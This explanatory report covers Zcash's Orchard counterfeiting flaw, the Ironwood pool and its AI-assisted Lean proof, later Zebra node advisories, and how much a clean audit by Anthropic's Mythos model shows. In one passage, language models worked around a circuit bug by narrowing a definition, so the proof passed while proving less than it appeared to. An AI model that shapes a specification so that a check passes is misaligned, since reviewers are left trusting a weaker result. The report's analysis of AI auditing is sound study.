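A forger didn't need to wait for Ironwood, either, because anyone could withdraw coins from Orchard throughout June and July, except on the day it was shut for repairs. Orchard's balance fell 19%, from about 4.54 million ZEC in early April to about 3.66 million when Ironwood opened. Many of those withdrawals were probably by owners who were worried or wanted to sell, but no one can tell from the public figures whether a forger made any of them. Anyone who waited for the new pool could only withdraw after all of these people.

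Another user doubted that anyone could verify the supply without violating holders' privacy or revealing that the shielded pools had a backdoor. Nodes verify it using only the amounts entering and leaving a pool, which have always been public, so no one has to look inside the pool.

The migration does have a smaller privacy drawback. ZODL warns users that the amount they move from Orchard to Ironwood will be visible on the blockchain, whichever wallet they use, although the sender and recipient stay hidden. Someone who already knows roughly what a person owns could easily recognise a sum like 1,283.47 ZEC. Splitting it into several round amounts and moving them on different days would make this harder.

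Privacy also gives people a reason to wait. Galaxy Research notes that people who move to Ironwood early are hidden among far fewer users, while the risk of a shortfall is a reason to leave Orchard early. ZODL recommends moving, but tells users that their funds are safe and that there is no deadline. This is good advice for people who care about privacy if nobody forged coins, but otherwise those who wait longest could lose money. ZODL can't know whether anyone forged coins, so "safe" seems too strong.

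The forum user who had asked about compensation also asked whether developers should identify the fake coins and burn them. Developers can't identify the fake coins, so they can't burn them. The Zcash Protocol Developers' design documents don't provide for compensation, and under the turnstile, whoever withdraws last bears the loss.

### From proposal to activation

Developers had agreed on the rules by 8 June. The Block reported that ZODL was then aiming for late July, although Wilcox said the timing was uncertain. The June draft by the Zcash Protocol Developers still left open the activation height, the final text of the transaction format and any further changes to the circuit. In July, Shielded Labs questioned whether the upgrade was ready.

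Ironwood activated on schedule at block 3,428,143, as part of the NU6.3 network upgrade. The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026) quotes an X post by ZODL's Josh Swihart: "Orchard was fixed in 5 days and replaced in 60." The 60 days run from Hornby's discovery of the flaw. Several organisations contributed to Ironwood, but Swihart said that 14 ZODL engineers had written 82% of the changes merged into Zcash's protocol and wallet code for the repair and the migration.

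The balances below come from Galaxy Research and The Block, apart from the April figure, which is ZecHub's.

| Date | ZEC in Orchard | ZEC in Ironwood |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | 4.54 million | Not yet open |
| 28 July, at activation | About 3.66 million | 0 |
| 28 July, early afternoon in New York | About 3.6 million | 40,207 |
| 30 July | About 3.29 million | 410,000–413,000 |

Galaxy Research calculated that about 11% of Orchard's balance had moved in two days. The true share is probably nearer 10%, because Orchard's balance had fallen by only about 370,000 ZEC. At least 30,000 of the ZEC in Ironwood must have come from elsewhere, such as transparent addresses. New payments to Orchard addresses now go to Ironwood, which would explain the difference.

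The figures for 30 July seem to be the latest in any written report. A public tracker shows the migration's progress, and anyone with a Zcash node can read the balances directly.

ZEC fell about 9% to $460 on the day of activation and then recovered to about $475, according to The Block. Three weeks earlier, on 7 July, it had risen more than 12% on the promise of a proof, after Project Tachyon published details of its work to verify Ironwood. The rise took ZEC past $500 for the first time since early June, according to The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026). The price had slipped back to $478 by the time CoinMarketCap published *ZEC Jumps 12% as Zcash Nears Proof Against Counterfeit Bugs* (2026).

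### What the proof establishes

The turnstile deals with any coins forged in Orchard, but it doesn't stop someone from using a new flaw to forge coins inside Ironwood, the risk that had worried some forum users most. Shielded Labs had announced on 4 June that it was starting a project to formally verify the Orchard circuit, and Project Tachyon took up the same problem for Ironwood.

Three teams wrote more than 2,700 theorems in Lean in just over a month, and the proof was ready to announce on 28 July, the day Ironwood opened. The main property they proved is balance integrity, which means that no set of transactions can take more value out of the pool than people have put in.

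This is broader than the circuit soundness that zkSecurity had proved in its review. Circuit soundness concerns one Action at a time, whereas balance integrity concerns the whole history of the pool. To get from one to the other, a proof has to establish several more things:

- Anyone who spends a note with a nonzero value is spending a note that really is in the commitment tree.
- Nobody can spend the same note twice under different serial numbers.
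- The values of the notes spent and created in a transaction match the public change in the pool's balance.

A failure of any one of these would let someone create coins, and the Orchard flaw was a failure of the second. An earlier Lean proof about double-spending did not reveal the flaw because it assumed that the same secret key produced both serial numbers. A theorem about the whole pool can't assume this, because a forger chooses which keys to use.

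On the day of activation, Bowe wrote that soundness of the zero-knowledge proofs "would have been great on its own", but that the teams had gone further by "eliminating all sources of undetectable counterfeiting bugs from the new Ironwood protocol", The Block reported.

The Ironwood proof concerns undetectable counterfeiting. It wouldn't rule out a counterfeiting bug in the code that handles transparent coins, which Zcash could in principle still have, but people would be able to see the damage and respond. Bitcoin had such a bug in 2010, which let someone create 184 billion bitcoins, far more than the 21 million that should ever exist. Users noticed the new coins at once because amounts on Bitcoin's ledger are public, and they rolled the ledger back. Vadim Zacodil, a former contributor to the NEAR Protocol, compared this case with Zcash, The Block reported.

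### The assumptions and what the proof leaves out

ZODL describes the proof as "a strong guarantee rather than an absolute one", partly because it rests on cryptographic assumptions. Mathematicians can prove that forging coins would require solving certain problems, but they can't currently prove that those problems are hard to solve.

One of these problems is the discrete logarithm. Multiplying a point on an elliptic curve by a large number is easy, but finding that number from the starting point and the result is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible with ordinary computers. A large enough quantum computer could do it. According to the Zcash Protocol Developers' design documents, such an attacker would no longer be bound by the commitments that record what Orchard notes contain. The attacker could, for example, create a note worth 1 ZEC and later open its commitment as a note worth 1,000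 ZEC.

Ironwood prepares Zcash for quantum attacks. Each note's commitment includes a random-looking number that hides the note's contents. In older Orchard notes, the wallet derives that number from a seed and a value tied to the note's position. In Ironwood notes, the number also depends on the recipient and the amount, so changing either would change it. If quantum computers ever force Zcash to abandon its present cryptography, a future protocol could use this link to tell real notes from forged ones. Nobody has yet fully specified that protocol, and Ironwood payments are no more secure against a quantum attacker in the meantime.

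The proof also leaves out privacy, a large omission because privacy is Zcash's main selling point. If a bug exposed the amount of every payment in Ironwood, balance integrity would still hold, because nobody would have created any coins.

The proof might not rule out theft either. A thief who spends someone else's note once leaves the pool's total unchanged, so a theorem about the total need not exclude this. The proof probably does cover the weakness that made theft possible in Orchard, since the same missing equation also allowed double-spending, but it wouldn't necessarily cover other ways to steal.

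On 7 July, Wilcox had said the project was close to a proof that Zcash's latest shielded pools contained no undetectable counterfeiting bugs. ZODL's description is more accurate because it includes the assumptions and restricts the claim to the protocol's design.

### How much of the work AI did

Project Tachyon said that AI-assisted proof generation had done in weeks what once took years, The Block reported. This is believable, because more than 2,700 theorems in just over a month is roughly 80 a day, which would be hard for three teams to write by hand. However, there is no public breakdown of which parts were written by models and which by people, and the comparison with "years" is the project's own.

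It doesn't matter who wrote most of the 2,700 theorems. Lean checks each step and rejects wrong ones, whether a mathematician or a language model wrote them. Most theorems in a project like this are also intermediate results, used only to prove later ones.

People still have to read the definitions and the final statement, because Lean can't check whether they describe the real Ironwood. In June, language models had worked around the bug in the Sinsemilla hash circuit by defining every message to have at least one piece. A similar shortcut in a definition of Ironwood could leave the final theorem true but weaker than it looked. AI did much of the work of proving, but people still had about as much to review carefully as before, and much less time to do it.

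### Whether the proof covers the code

The proof's mathematical model had probably not been linked to the software by the time Ironwood activated. On 14 July, two weeks before activation, zkSecurity and the Tachyon Foundation were still working on the software check that would tie the model to the real circuit, and none of the announcements at activation mentioned that this work was finished. ZODL writes that the proof covers "the design rather than every line of code implementing it", and that security reviews and audits covered what a proof can't.

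ZODL's sentence would still be true even if zkSecurity and Tachyon had finished the link, because the circuit is only part of the software. Nodes also have to keep the list of used serial numbers, add up the pool balances and check each proof correctly, and a theorem about the protocol assumes that they do.

The gap matters most in the circuit's Rust code and in the code that checks proofs, where a mistake could again allow forgery that nobody could detect from the ledger. Mistakes in handling serial numbers and pool balances are less worrying because both are public. If a faulty node accepted a repeated serial number or let a balance go negative, anyone could find the error on the ledger afterwards.

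Ironwood's turnstile would limit the damage to the rest of the currency. People with money in Ironwood would face the same risk that Orchard's users had faced since 2022, though they would have much better evidence that the design itself is sound.

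## Flaws found in Zcash software after the audit

Ironwood gave Zcash better protection against forgery, but it couldn't show whether Mythos had missed anything in June. The flaws people reported over the next six months provide some evidence.

By early December 2026, no one appears to have reported a new flaw that would let an attacker forge coins or steal funds. Researchers did report more than 20 flaws in Zebra, the Zcash Foundation's node software, and some were probably present when Mythos ran. The Zebra flaws don't clearly contradict Wilcox, who wrote only that Mythos had found no more serious bugs in "the Zcash protocol" and didn't say whether that included node software. Any flaw that developers introduced after 12 June is not evidence against the audit.

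### Flaws in the protocol and its circuits

The public vulnerability databases OSV and GitLab list a critical Zcash advisory published after the audit, on 6 July 2026 according to OSV. It describes the Orchard flaw that Hornby found in May, which developers had repaired a month before the advisory came out. Advisories can lag by a month or more, so a flaw found in November might not be public yet.

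The empty-message bug that zkSecurity described in July comes closest to contradicting Wilcox's statement. This circuit flaw was in the code in June but was harmless to Zcash. The statement would be accurate whether Mythos missed the bug or found it and someone judged it minor.

No second forgery flaw has been found in six months, which is mildly encouraging. Orchard's flaw went unnoticed for four years, but researchers now have much better tools than they had for most of that time.

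### Flaws in Zebra

The table lists the main Zebra flaws that became public after the audit. A peer is another node on the network, and syncing is how a node downloads and checks blocks to catch up with the others.

| Made public | Effect | Who found it | In the code when Mythos ran? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July | A malformed address in a request could crash a node | Not stated | Probably, unless developers had already repaired it |
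| 17 July, Zebra 6.1.0 | Stalled syncing, slow checks, oversized blocks | Not stated | Probably, at least in part |
| July, Zebra 6.2.1 | Invalid shielded payments could tie up a node's processor | Not stated | Unclear; it affected nodes only once Ironwood was active |
| September, Zebra 6.4.0 | Peers could disrupt syncing or get around a ban | Users ouicate and craftsoldier | Not stated |
| 25 September, Zebra 6.4.2 | A single message could crash a node | Google's OSS-Fuzz | No |
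| 16 November, Zebra 7.1.0 | Stalled syncing, exhausted memory | Foundry Digital and independent researchers | Not stated, but probably some of it |

In its notes on these releases, the Foundation gives a severity rating only for the September crash, which it rates high. It thanks many reporters by username but doesn't say whether any of them used AI. Some probably did, given how common the tools had become. In April, *Several Zcash Vulnerabilities Successfully Remediated* credited Claude Opus 4.6 with helping to analyse and repair that month's bugs.

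Researchers were already finding serious faults in Zebra before the audit. In May, *Zebra 4.5.0 Release* announced a fix for a critical one. Zebra had been undercounting the signature checks in some transparent payments, so it could have accepted a block that exceeded the network's limit on these checks. Nodes that disagree about a block can end up on different versions of the ledger.

The July crash had a simpler cause. According to GitLab's *GHSA-c8w6-x74f-vmg3* (2026), Zebra treated any correctly formatted address in one kind of request as valid. If the address failed a cryptographic check, the whole node shut down instead of rejecting the request.

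Zcash Foundation's *Zebra 6.1.0* (2026) fixed four flaws, one of which is the best candidate for a flaw that Mythos could have seen. A node recognises a block by a hash of its header, the short summary at the top. A peer could send a bad copy of a block with the same header as the real one. The node rejected the bad copy but kept the hash on a list of blocks it had already handled, which could stop it from processing the real block later.

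GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Zebra-State package* (2026) has an undated entry that seems to describe the same flaw. The entry's title links the flaw to NU5, the upgrade that opened Orchard in May 2022, so the faulty code was probably there throughout the audit. The same list includes other crashes and a bug that could corrupt data that wallets use to sync, but without dates it's impossible to tell which became public after June.

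Several explanations could reconcile the stalled-sync flaw with Wilcox's statement. Anthropic may not have run Mythos on Zebra, or Mythos may have examined Zebra and missed the flaw. Mythos may also have found the flaw, and someone may have decided that a stalled node wasn't "serious". That would be a fair judgement for someone worried about forged coins, but less fair for a miner whose node has fallen behind.

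The release notes don't credit anyone with finding the four flaws, so some of the July repairs could have come from Mythos's findings. Least Authority is another possible source, since it had sent its Zebra findings to selected developers two weeks before Wilcox's post.

### The September crash

The worst of the later Zebra flaws dates from version 6.4.0. Zcash Foundation's *Zebra 6.4.2 Release* (2026) explains that developers lost a check when they moved the code for reading transactions into a shared library. As a result, Zebra could read a certain kind of malformed transaction but crashed when it tried to write it out again.

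One flaw let any peer crash a node with a single message and repeat the attack each time the node restarted. Changing the node's settings didn't prevent this. The flaw put no funds at risk and couldn't make nodes apply different rules, but an attacker could have used it to keep many nodes offline.

Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously feeds random inputs to open-source software, found the crash first. Two outside researchers reported it independently after version 6.4.0 shipped. The fix came out two days after that version, according to the Zcash Foundation's *ZF Engineering Update* (2026) for late September, and the Foundation recalled both affected releases.

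Zebra 6.3.0 and earlier versions didn't have the flaw, so Mythos couldn't have found it in June. A routine code cleanup later introduced this high-severity crash bug, which shows how quickly an audit of node software goes out of date.

### The November advisories

Zebra 7.0.0, released on 22 October, fixed the flaws described in seven security advisories. Zcash Foundation's *Zebra 7.1.0* (2026) announced fixes for ten more advisories on 16 November. Most of the ten described ways a peer could stop a node from catching up with the network or make it run out of memory. The Foundation told node operators to upgrade immediately and said ordinary ZEC holders did not need to do anything.

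The mining company Foundry Digital reported one of the memory flaws. Zebra keeps recent blocks in memory in case a competing branch of the ledger overtakes the current one, and it was storing a separate copy of the data for each branch. Blocks with enough transparent outputs could exhaust a node's memory, and could do so again after every restart. Many simultaneous requests for address balances, for example through a public wallet service, could have a similar effect. A third flaw let a peer that sent a forged block get an honest peer banned in its place.

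The Foundation doesn't say when these flaws entered the code. Every node has to keep recent blocks, so the flaw that Foundry reported may well be old. Some of the syncing flaws could be newer. Zebra had trouble syncing after the Ironwood upgrade in July, and the Foundation changed its syncing code repeatedly in the following months.

Developers also had to fix the same kinds of problem more than once. They dealt with bad copies of blocks in July, September and November. The Zcash Foundation's *ZF Engineering Update* (2026) for late August describes repeated repairs to the limits on how much of a node's resources one source can use. One outside contributor finished an incomplete repair for an earlier advisory, and another closed a gap that let someone with a large range of internet addresses slowly take up all of a node's connections.

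If Anthropic did run Mythos on Zebra, these advisories suggest either that it missed a fair number of lesser bugs or that developers took months to fix the ones it found. If Anthropic ran it only on the circuits and proof system, the advisories aren't evidence of how well it performed.

### How NU7 closed the Sprout pool

NU7, the next network upgrade after Ironwood, took effect on 6 November at block 3,543,405, according to the Zcash Foundation's *ZF Engineering Update* (2026) for that fortnight. (Developers had used the name NU7 for Ironwood in a June draft.) The new upgrade cut the target time between blocks from 75 seconds to 25, and 60% of transaction fees now go to a reserve for future block rewards.

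NU7 also ended spending from Sprout, the oldest shielded pool, by retiring a transaction format. Every Zcash transaction has a version number that determines what it can contain. Leisten (2026) explained in *Zebra 7.0.0 Release* that NU7 nodes reject version 4 transactions but still accept versions 5 and 6. Sprout transfers can use only version 4, so any funds left in the pool became unspendable, even for someone who still has the right keys.

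Sprout holders can no longer withdraw their coins, which is much harsher than the treatment of Orchard, where holders still can. Ending withdrawals removes a small remaining risk to the rest of the currency. If anyone used the counterfeiting flaw disclosed in 2019 and left the forged coins in Sprout, those coins can't now enter circulation. But it also means that nobody can use future withdrawals to look for a shortfall in the pool.

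### The warning about Sapling

On 26 November, EconoTimes' *Zcash Developers Work on Response to Possible Cryptographic Risks* (2026) reported that developers were working on measures to protect shielded payments. The article named no flaw and gave no source. It also described NU7 as a proposal and told people to move their Sprout funds before it took effect, although the deadline for moving them had passed 20 days earlier.

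The source is almost certainly an article by Zakura, a developer of Zcash node software, titled "Riemann is solved. Zcash adapts." Basis Desk's *Zakura Proposes Faster Zcash Sapling Deprecation* (2026), an AI-written summary, links to it and gives its main figures. Zakura wanted the network to stop accepting payments into the old Sapling pool, which still held about 400,000 ZEC, as a precaution rather than in response to a newly found bug.

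Sapling's proofs depend on pairings, which map points on elliptic curves to values in a large finite field. An attacker who could solve the discrete logarithm problem in that field could forge proofs and so create coins inside Sapling. The best methods for solving this problem and for factoring large numbers both belong to the number field sieve family, so progress in factoring is a reason to watch pairings more closely. Ironwood and transparent payments don't use pairings.

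The attack is far too expensive to be practical. Zakura estimated that breaking Sapling's pairings would cost around $100 sextillion, based on the cost of factoring RSA-260, a 260-digit test number that the AI company Cognition factored in September. Zakura estimated that even if someone made the method a billion times faster, the attack would still cost at least $1 trillion. That is more than 3,000 times the roughly $300 million in the pool, which is the most a forger could withdraw.

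The reference to Riemann in Zakura's title is misleading. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced a computer-checked proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that month, but Sophie Schmieg wrote in Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) that the result means "nothing at all" for cryptography. The factoring record is a better but still weak reason for caution. Smith (2026) also called the risk speculative in *Zcash Developers Urge $300M Move From Legacy Sapling Pool* and reported that no working attack was known.

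Closing Sapling was also an older idea. In April, a forum post titled *Sapling withdraw-only discussion kickoff* suggested ending deposits one year after a community decision, probably in June 2027. The author expected people to move to Orchard, but a month later Orchard turned out to have a far more urgent problem.

Closing the Sapling pool to deposits should inconvenience few people. Less than 2.6% of transactions in the previous 30 days had used Sapling, and miners, who can switch to Ironwood, accounted for about two thirds of those flows. Zakura also proposed preparing an emergency freeze. Sapling's keys and note commitments don't depend on pairings, so owners could later recover frozen coins with a different kind of proof, an option that people who left money in Sprout don't have.

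None of this affects the Mythos result, because an audit checks whether the code correctly implements a cryptographic design. The underlying mathematical problem could become easier to solve even if the code were perfect.

### Later security funding

Grants for security work have been small compared with the sums at stake. Zcash Community Grants (2026) recorded in the minutes of its 31 August meeting that it had approved a project to check librustzcash, the shared wallet library, for timing leaks. Software can reveal a secret key if it takes longer to run with some keys than with others. The applicant had asked for $10,000 to document which parts of the code avoid such leaks and add tests to keep them that way. The applicant was also discussing a broader version of the project with the committee.

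The committee declined a $45,000 proposal to insert bugs modelled on past Zebra defects and see whether Zebra's tests caught them. The applicant cited four advisories in which a defect came back even though a test existed and passed. A committee member said people had already tried the tool and it produced many false positives. That is a good reason to reject the tool, but the repeated repairs to Zebra's syncing code suggest the applicant was right that Zebra's tests miss recurring defects. The committee also declined a proposal for reusable security tests of the code that checks Halo2 proofs.

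Runtime Verification asked for $30,000 in its *Grant Application* to prove parts of Zebra correct in four weeks. It chose the code that adds up amounts, reads message lengths and compares block heights, because a mistake there could create ZEC or split the network. The firm planned to translate the Rust code into Lean with a tool called Aeneas, which would avoid the hand copying that weakened zkSecurity's proof. It's unclear whether the committee funded the project. The work probably wouldn't have prevented most of the flaws in the later advisories, which came from how Zebra handled hostile peers and limited its memory use.

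Less is public about what Shielded Labs has paid for since the audit. It's unclear whether the organization extended Hornby's three-month contract or filled the two posts it was recruiting for in June.

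## How much a clean result from Mythos shows

How far a holder of ZEC should have relaxed on 12 June depends on two probabilities. One is the chance, before the audit, that Zcash still contained a serious flaw. Call it p. The other is the chance that the audit would have found such a flaw if there was one. Call it d, for detection. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, the chance that a serious flaw remains after a clean result is:

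p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If 20 of 100 currencies like Zcash have a serious flaw, p is 20%. If d is 50%, audits of all 100 will find the flaw in ten of them and pass the other 90. Ten of those 90 are also flawed, so a clean result leaves a risk of about 11%.

| Risk before the audit (p) | After a clean result, d = 20% | d = 50% | d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 17% | 11% | 2.4% |
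| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% |

These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has published d for the Zcash audit and nobody can measure p. People could reasonably have started from different rows, since the Orchard flaw might have been an isolated mistake or a sign of other flaws. Someone who started at 50% and thought the audit excellent would still have ended up more worried than someone who started at 5% and ignored it.

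For the audit to catch a flaw, it had to cover the faulty code, the model had to flag the flaw, and a person had to recognise it as real and serious. If the chances of these steps were 80%, 60% and 90%, d would be about 43%, and a clean result would lower a 20% risk to about 12%. Shielded Labs and Anthropic haven't disclosed the audit's scope, so outsiders can't even estimate the first chance.

The formula also assumes that sound code always gets a clean result, which is true only if people discard the false alarms. Cloudflare found that a model asked to look for bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, although it thought Mythos Preview was clearly better in this respect. So Mythos probably flagged something in Zcash that someone then judged false or minor.

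### What Mythos found elsewhere

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model rated 6,202 of its findings high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real vulnerabilities and 62.4% to be high or critical.

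These rates measure how often Mythos was right when it reported a flaw, but a holder of ZEC needed to know how often it reports a flaw when one exists. A model that found one flaw in a hundred and described it correctly would have a perfect confirmation rate and a d of 1%.

The counts still suggest that d is well above zero, even in software that many people have already examined. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a widely used cryptography library, that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. This is the most relevant of Anthropic's examples because it too could let a false statement pass a cryptographic check.

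XBOW, a security company that tests models by having them attack websites, compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6. According to a repost of XBOW's *Mythos for Offensive Security*, Mythos missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities, and 55% fewer when both models had the source code, as an auditor of Zcash would. A 55% cut would leave Mythos missing 27% of a set of flaws if Opus 4.6 missed 60% of them, or 9% if Opus 4.6 missed 20%.

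Anthropic chose most of the published successes. Schneier on Security called them a "highlight reel" in the spring and pointed out that the rate of false alarms in Mythos's raw output was unpublished. Mythos's severity ratings also need checking. Of the 27 findings discussed in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Mythos rated 13 too high and one too low compared with their final ratings. The one rated too low is more worrying for an audit that reports only "serious" bugs, because a busy reviewer might never reach it.

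### HAWK, AES and the effort behind a search

Mythos Preview has also found a mathematical weakness in HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that its designers hoped would resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years as a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a researcher and a group of Mythos agents found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Leiden University, whose researchers helped design HAWK, acknowledged the finding in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

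The search took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs. The researcher wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave practical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. So at about the time of the Zcash audit, Mythos could find something specialists had overlooked if given enough computing time. It isn't known whether Anthropic spent anything like $100,000 on Zcash.

A model that can find a hidden symmetry in HAWK won't necessarily notice that a circuit lacks an equation, but the HAWK result makes it hard to argue that Zcash's cryptography was too difficult for Mythos.

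Anthropic's other experiment gives more reason for caution about a clean result. Anthropic asked Mythos to improve on the best known attacks against the weakened versions of AES that cryptographers study. AES is the most widely used cipher of its type. The first runs produced nothing, and one ended with the conclusion that "it found nothing because there's nothing easy to find", since so many people had already studied AES.

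The researcher told the model that it was giving up too early and should look for new ideas. Over the following days, with only a few more similar messages, Mythos worked out an attack on seven-round AES-128 that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The full cipher has ten rounds, and the attack remains far from practical. If the researcher had stopped after the first runs, Anthropic would have had a clean result on a problem where the same model could find an attack.

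Orchard had a similar reputation. A model that has read about Zcash will have learned that leading cryptographers studied the circuit for years, and might conclude that further searching is pointless. The Orchard flaw had been discovered two weeks earlier by a man whose firm supplied the prompts. If those prompts mentioned the discovery, they would have made that conclusion less likely.

### What Mythos missed in curl

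The best-documented case of Mythos finding little is curl, a program and library for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Like Orchard, it had already received a lot of scrutiny. Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the preceding eight to ten months.

On 6 May 2026, curl's developers received a report that someone with access to Mythos had produced for them. The model had analysed 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's security team found that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, thanked Anthropic for the scan, but concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing and that the model was at most slightly better than earlier tools. He also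 expected people to find more flaws.

Mythos's report in May accounts for one of the 49 vulnerabilities that curl's next three releases fixed in just over five months. The first of these releases, on 24 June, fixed 18, a record. AISLE (2026), a security company whose system can run on different models, found six of the 18, including one that had been in curl since March 2001. The other two releases fixed nine and 22 more, according to Stenberg's *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*.

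Developers may have introduced some of the 49 after the scan, so this isn't a proper miss rate, but many were old. curl's vulnerability data for October includes at least eight flaws in versions that predate the scan. According to its report, Mythos found no memory-safety vulnerabilities (errors in which a program uses memory it shouldn't), and the areas it covered included the code for the HTTP/2 web protocol. *CVE-2026-10536* describes such an error in a rarely used HTTP/2 option, present in every curl version from 7.88.0 to 8.20.0. The error was almost certainly in the code that Mythos read.

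Mythos looks better if only serious flaws count. Of the 49, curl's developers rated one high and none critical. Someone at Anthropic found that one in September with the company's new OSS Scanner, and Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, called it one of the worst in curl for a long time. A malicious server could in principle have used it to run code on the computer of someone uploading a file. It isn't clear whether the flaw was already in the code in May. A statement that Mythos had found no serious bugs in curl would have been true either way, but a fair guide to the code only if the flaw was added later.

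A later scan of curl shows how much the threshold for reporting matters. In November, OSS Scanner sent curl's developers 45 supposed vulnerabilities. They confirmed five, all low in severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Anthropic apparently hasn't said which model the scanner uses. A strict threshold, like the one Stenberg suspected behind the short list in May, saves developers work but may leave out a real flaw that the model rated as uncertain. With billions of dollars at stake in Zcash, a long list would have been worth checking even if it contained many false alarms.

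### A measured miss rate

Measuring d requires running the model on code whose flaws are already known. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) did this for one kind of flaw, in which a web application lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request. Mythos found 20 (13.9%) of the 144 such flaws that people had confirmed in four codebases. Four out of five of its reports were correct.

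Fourteen of the 16 other models and settings in the main comparison found more than Mythos. Opus 4.8, which had found the Orchard flaw, found 14.3%, about the same as Mythos, and the older Opus 4.7 found 23.5%. If d for Zcash were 13.9%, a clean result would reduce a 20% risk only to about 18%.

There are good reasons not to apply that figure to Zcash. Spotting these flaws requires understanding who should have access to what in a particular business, which isn't needed to check circuits. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and it scored Mythos's results differently from the others. Semgrep also sells a competing product, although it acknowledged this and left that product out of the main ranking.

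The effect of the harness may be the more useful finding for Zcash. Semgrep ran one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in three different harnesses, and the share of flaws it found varied by a factor of 6.5, a bigger gap than between any two models in the main comparison. Knowing that Anthropic used Mythos on Zcash, and even knowing exactly how good Mythos is, therefore leaves d very uncertain.

### How the result changed for OpenVM

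The closest parallel to a clean audit of Zcash is zkSecurity's work on OpenVM. Before it found the critical bug in OpenVM, the firm scanned the code with four general-purpose models, first using a simple prompt and then its experts' instructions. The models made valid observations and confidently labelled several as critical or high severity, but Chaliasos and Pham write that none was exploitable.

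If zkSecurity had stopped there, it would have missed a serious bug in OpenVM that let a dishonest prover forge a check that many signatures and proofs depend on. It could still have truthfully announced that four model versions, using two sets of instructions, had found no serious bug.

The firm then ran zkao, its own AI auditor, for more than nine and a half hours. The staff only had time to skim its many findings, but one stood out, partly because zkao had written a clear report and a small demonstration. People confirmed the flaw, and OpenVM's developers also rated it critical and fixed it.

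Chaliasos and Pham think the earlier scans failed because of how they divided the code. A coding tool typically gives each agent one folder and prompts it to list bugs. That works for a library of separate cryptographic functions. But in OpenVM, one module may be safe only if another has already checked a value, and an agent reading only the first module finds nothing wrong. Their remedy is to have agents report what each module assumes, so that another agent can look for assumptions that nothing enforces. zkSecurity has a commercial interest in this explanation, but it fits the Orchard flaw, in which otherwise correct code relied on a missing link to the starting point.

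The discovery also depended on a person choosing the right finding from a long list. The staff did not examine every finding in depth, so they may have missed other valuable ones, and the same could be true of the Zcash audit.

### Why a second clean result adds less

Some misses are due to chance, and repeated runs reduce them. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, a security company's account of more than 500 hours of testing, reports that the number and severity of findings varied by up to 30% between runs on the same target. Chance also played a part in the HAWK work, where one agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, but a second agent pursued it and persuaded the first.

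Repeating an audit with the same model does little to reveal a kind of flaw that the model tends to overlook every time. Related models probably overlook many of the same kinds, because their makers train them on much of the same public code and published audits. A type of mistake that few people have written about will be unfamiliar to all of them. Stenberg observed in May that AI tools had found many new instances of known kinds of error in curl, but no new kind.

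Suppose that half of all serious flaws are familiar, and any audit finds these 90% of the time, while the other half are unfamiliar, and any audit finds these 10% of the time. Each audit then has a d of 50% overall, and the first clean result reduces a 20% risk to 11%. A flaw that the first audit missed is nine times as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar, so a second audit has only an 18% chance of finding it. A second clean result therefore reduces the risk to about 9%, compared with about 6% if the second audit still had a 50% chance of finding the flaw.

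The Mythos audit may also have shared Hornby's blind spots, since his firm reportedly wrote the prompts. A review that uses a different method adds more information. AISLE found old flaws in curl within weeks of the Mythos scan, but this is weak evidence because many other people were also searching and AISLE was promoting its product. For Zcash, people at zkSecurity read the repaired code and attempted a formal proof. The ways such a proof can fail don't depend on what a model has seen before. But language models translated the circuit for the proof, so the two reviews weren't fully independent.

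### Whether AI auditing favours attackers or defenders

The strongest argument for finding the June result reassuring is that d was probably higher for Zcash than in the published cases where Mythos did badly. Most of the Orchard circuit's logic fits in one file, whereas curl has 178,000 lines. Anthropic's staff ran the model themselves, with guidance from someone who had just found the worst flaw in the system. Opus 4.8 had already proved able to find that flaw, and Mythos was stronger on most security tests.

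Shared blind spots also offer some protection, because a criminal who used Mythos on Zcash in July would have tended to miss whatever Anthropic had missed in June. The clean result was thus better evidence that attackers with the same tools would find nothing than that Zcash had no flaws. It was much weaker evidence about attackers with later models, better harnesses, or the patience to run a model a hundred times.

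The critics worried about those attackers. A Zcash forum user had already imagined a North Korean hacker finding the next bug first. Eli Ben-Sasson, a cryptographer and another co-founder of Zcash, said that the project had been lucky that a well-meaning researcher found the Orchard flaw, and that next time attackers might be the first to use AI. InternetUA's *Нова ера хакерства* (2026), a Ukrainian report of a Bloomberg article, includes his remarks and those of Nicole Farrar, co-chief executive of the cryptography company o1Labs. She said that open code lets attackers study everything, and that AI makes this much easier.

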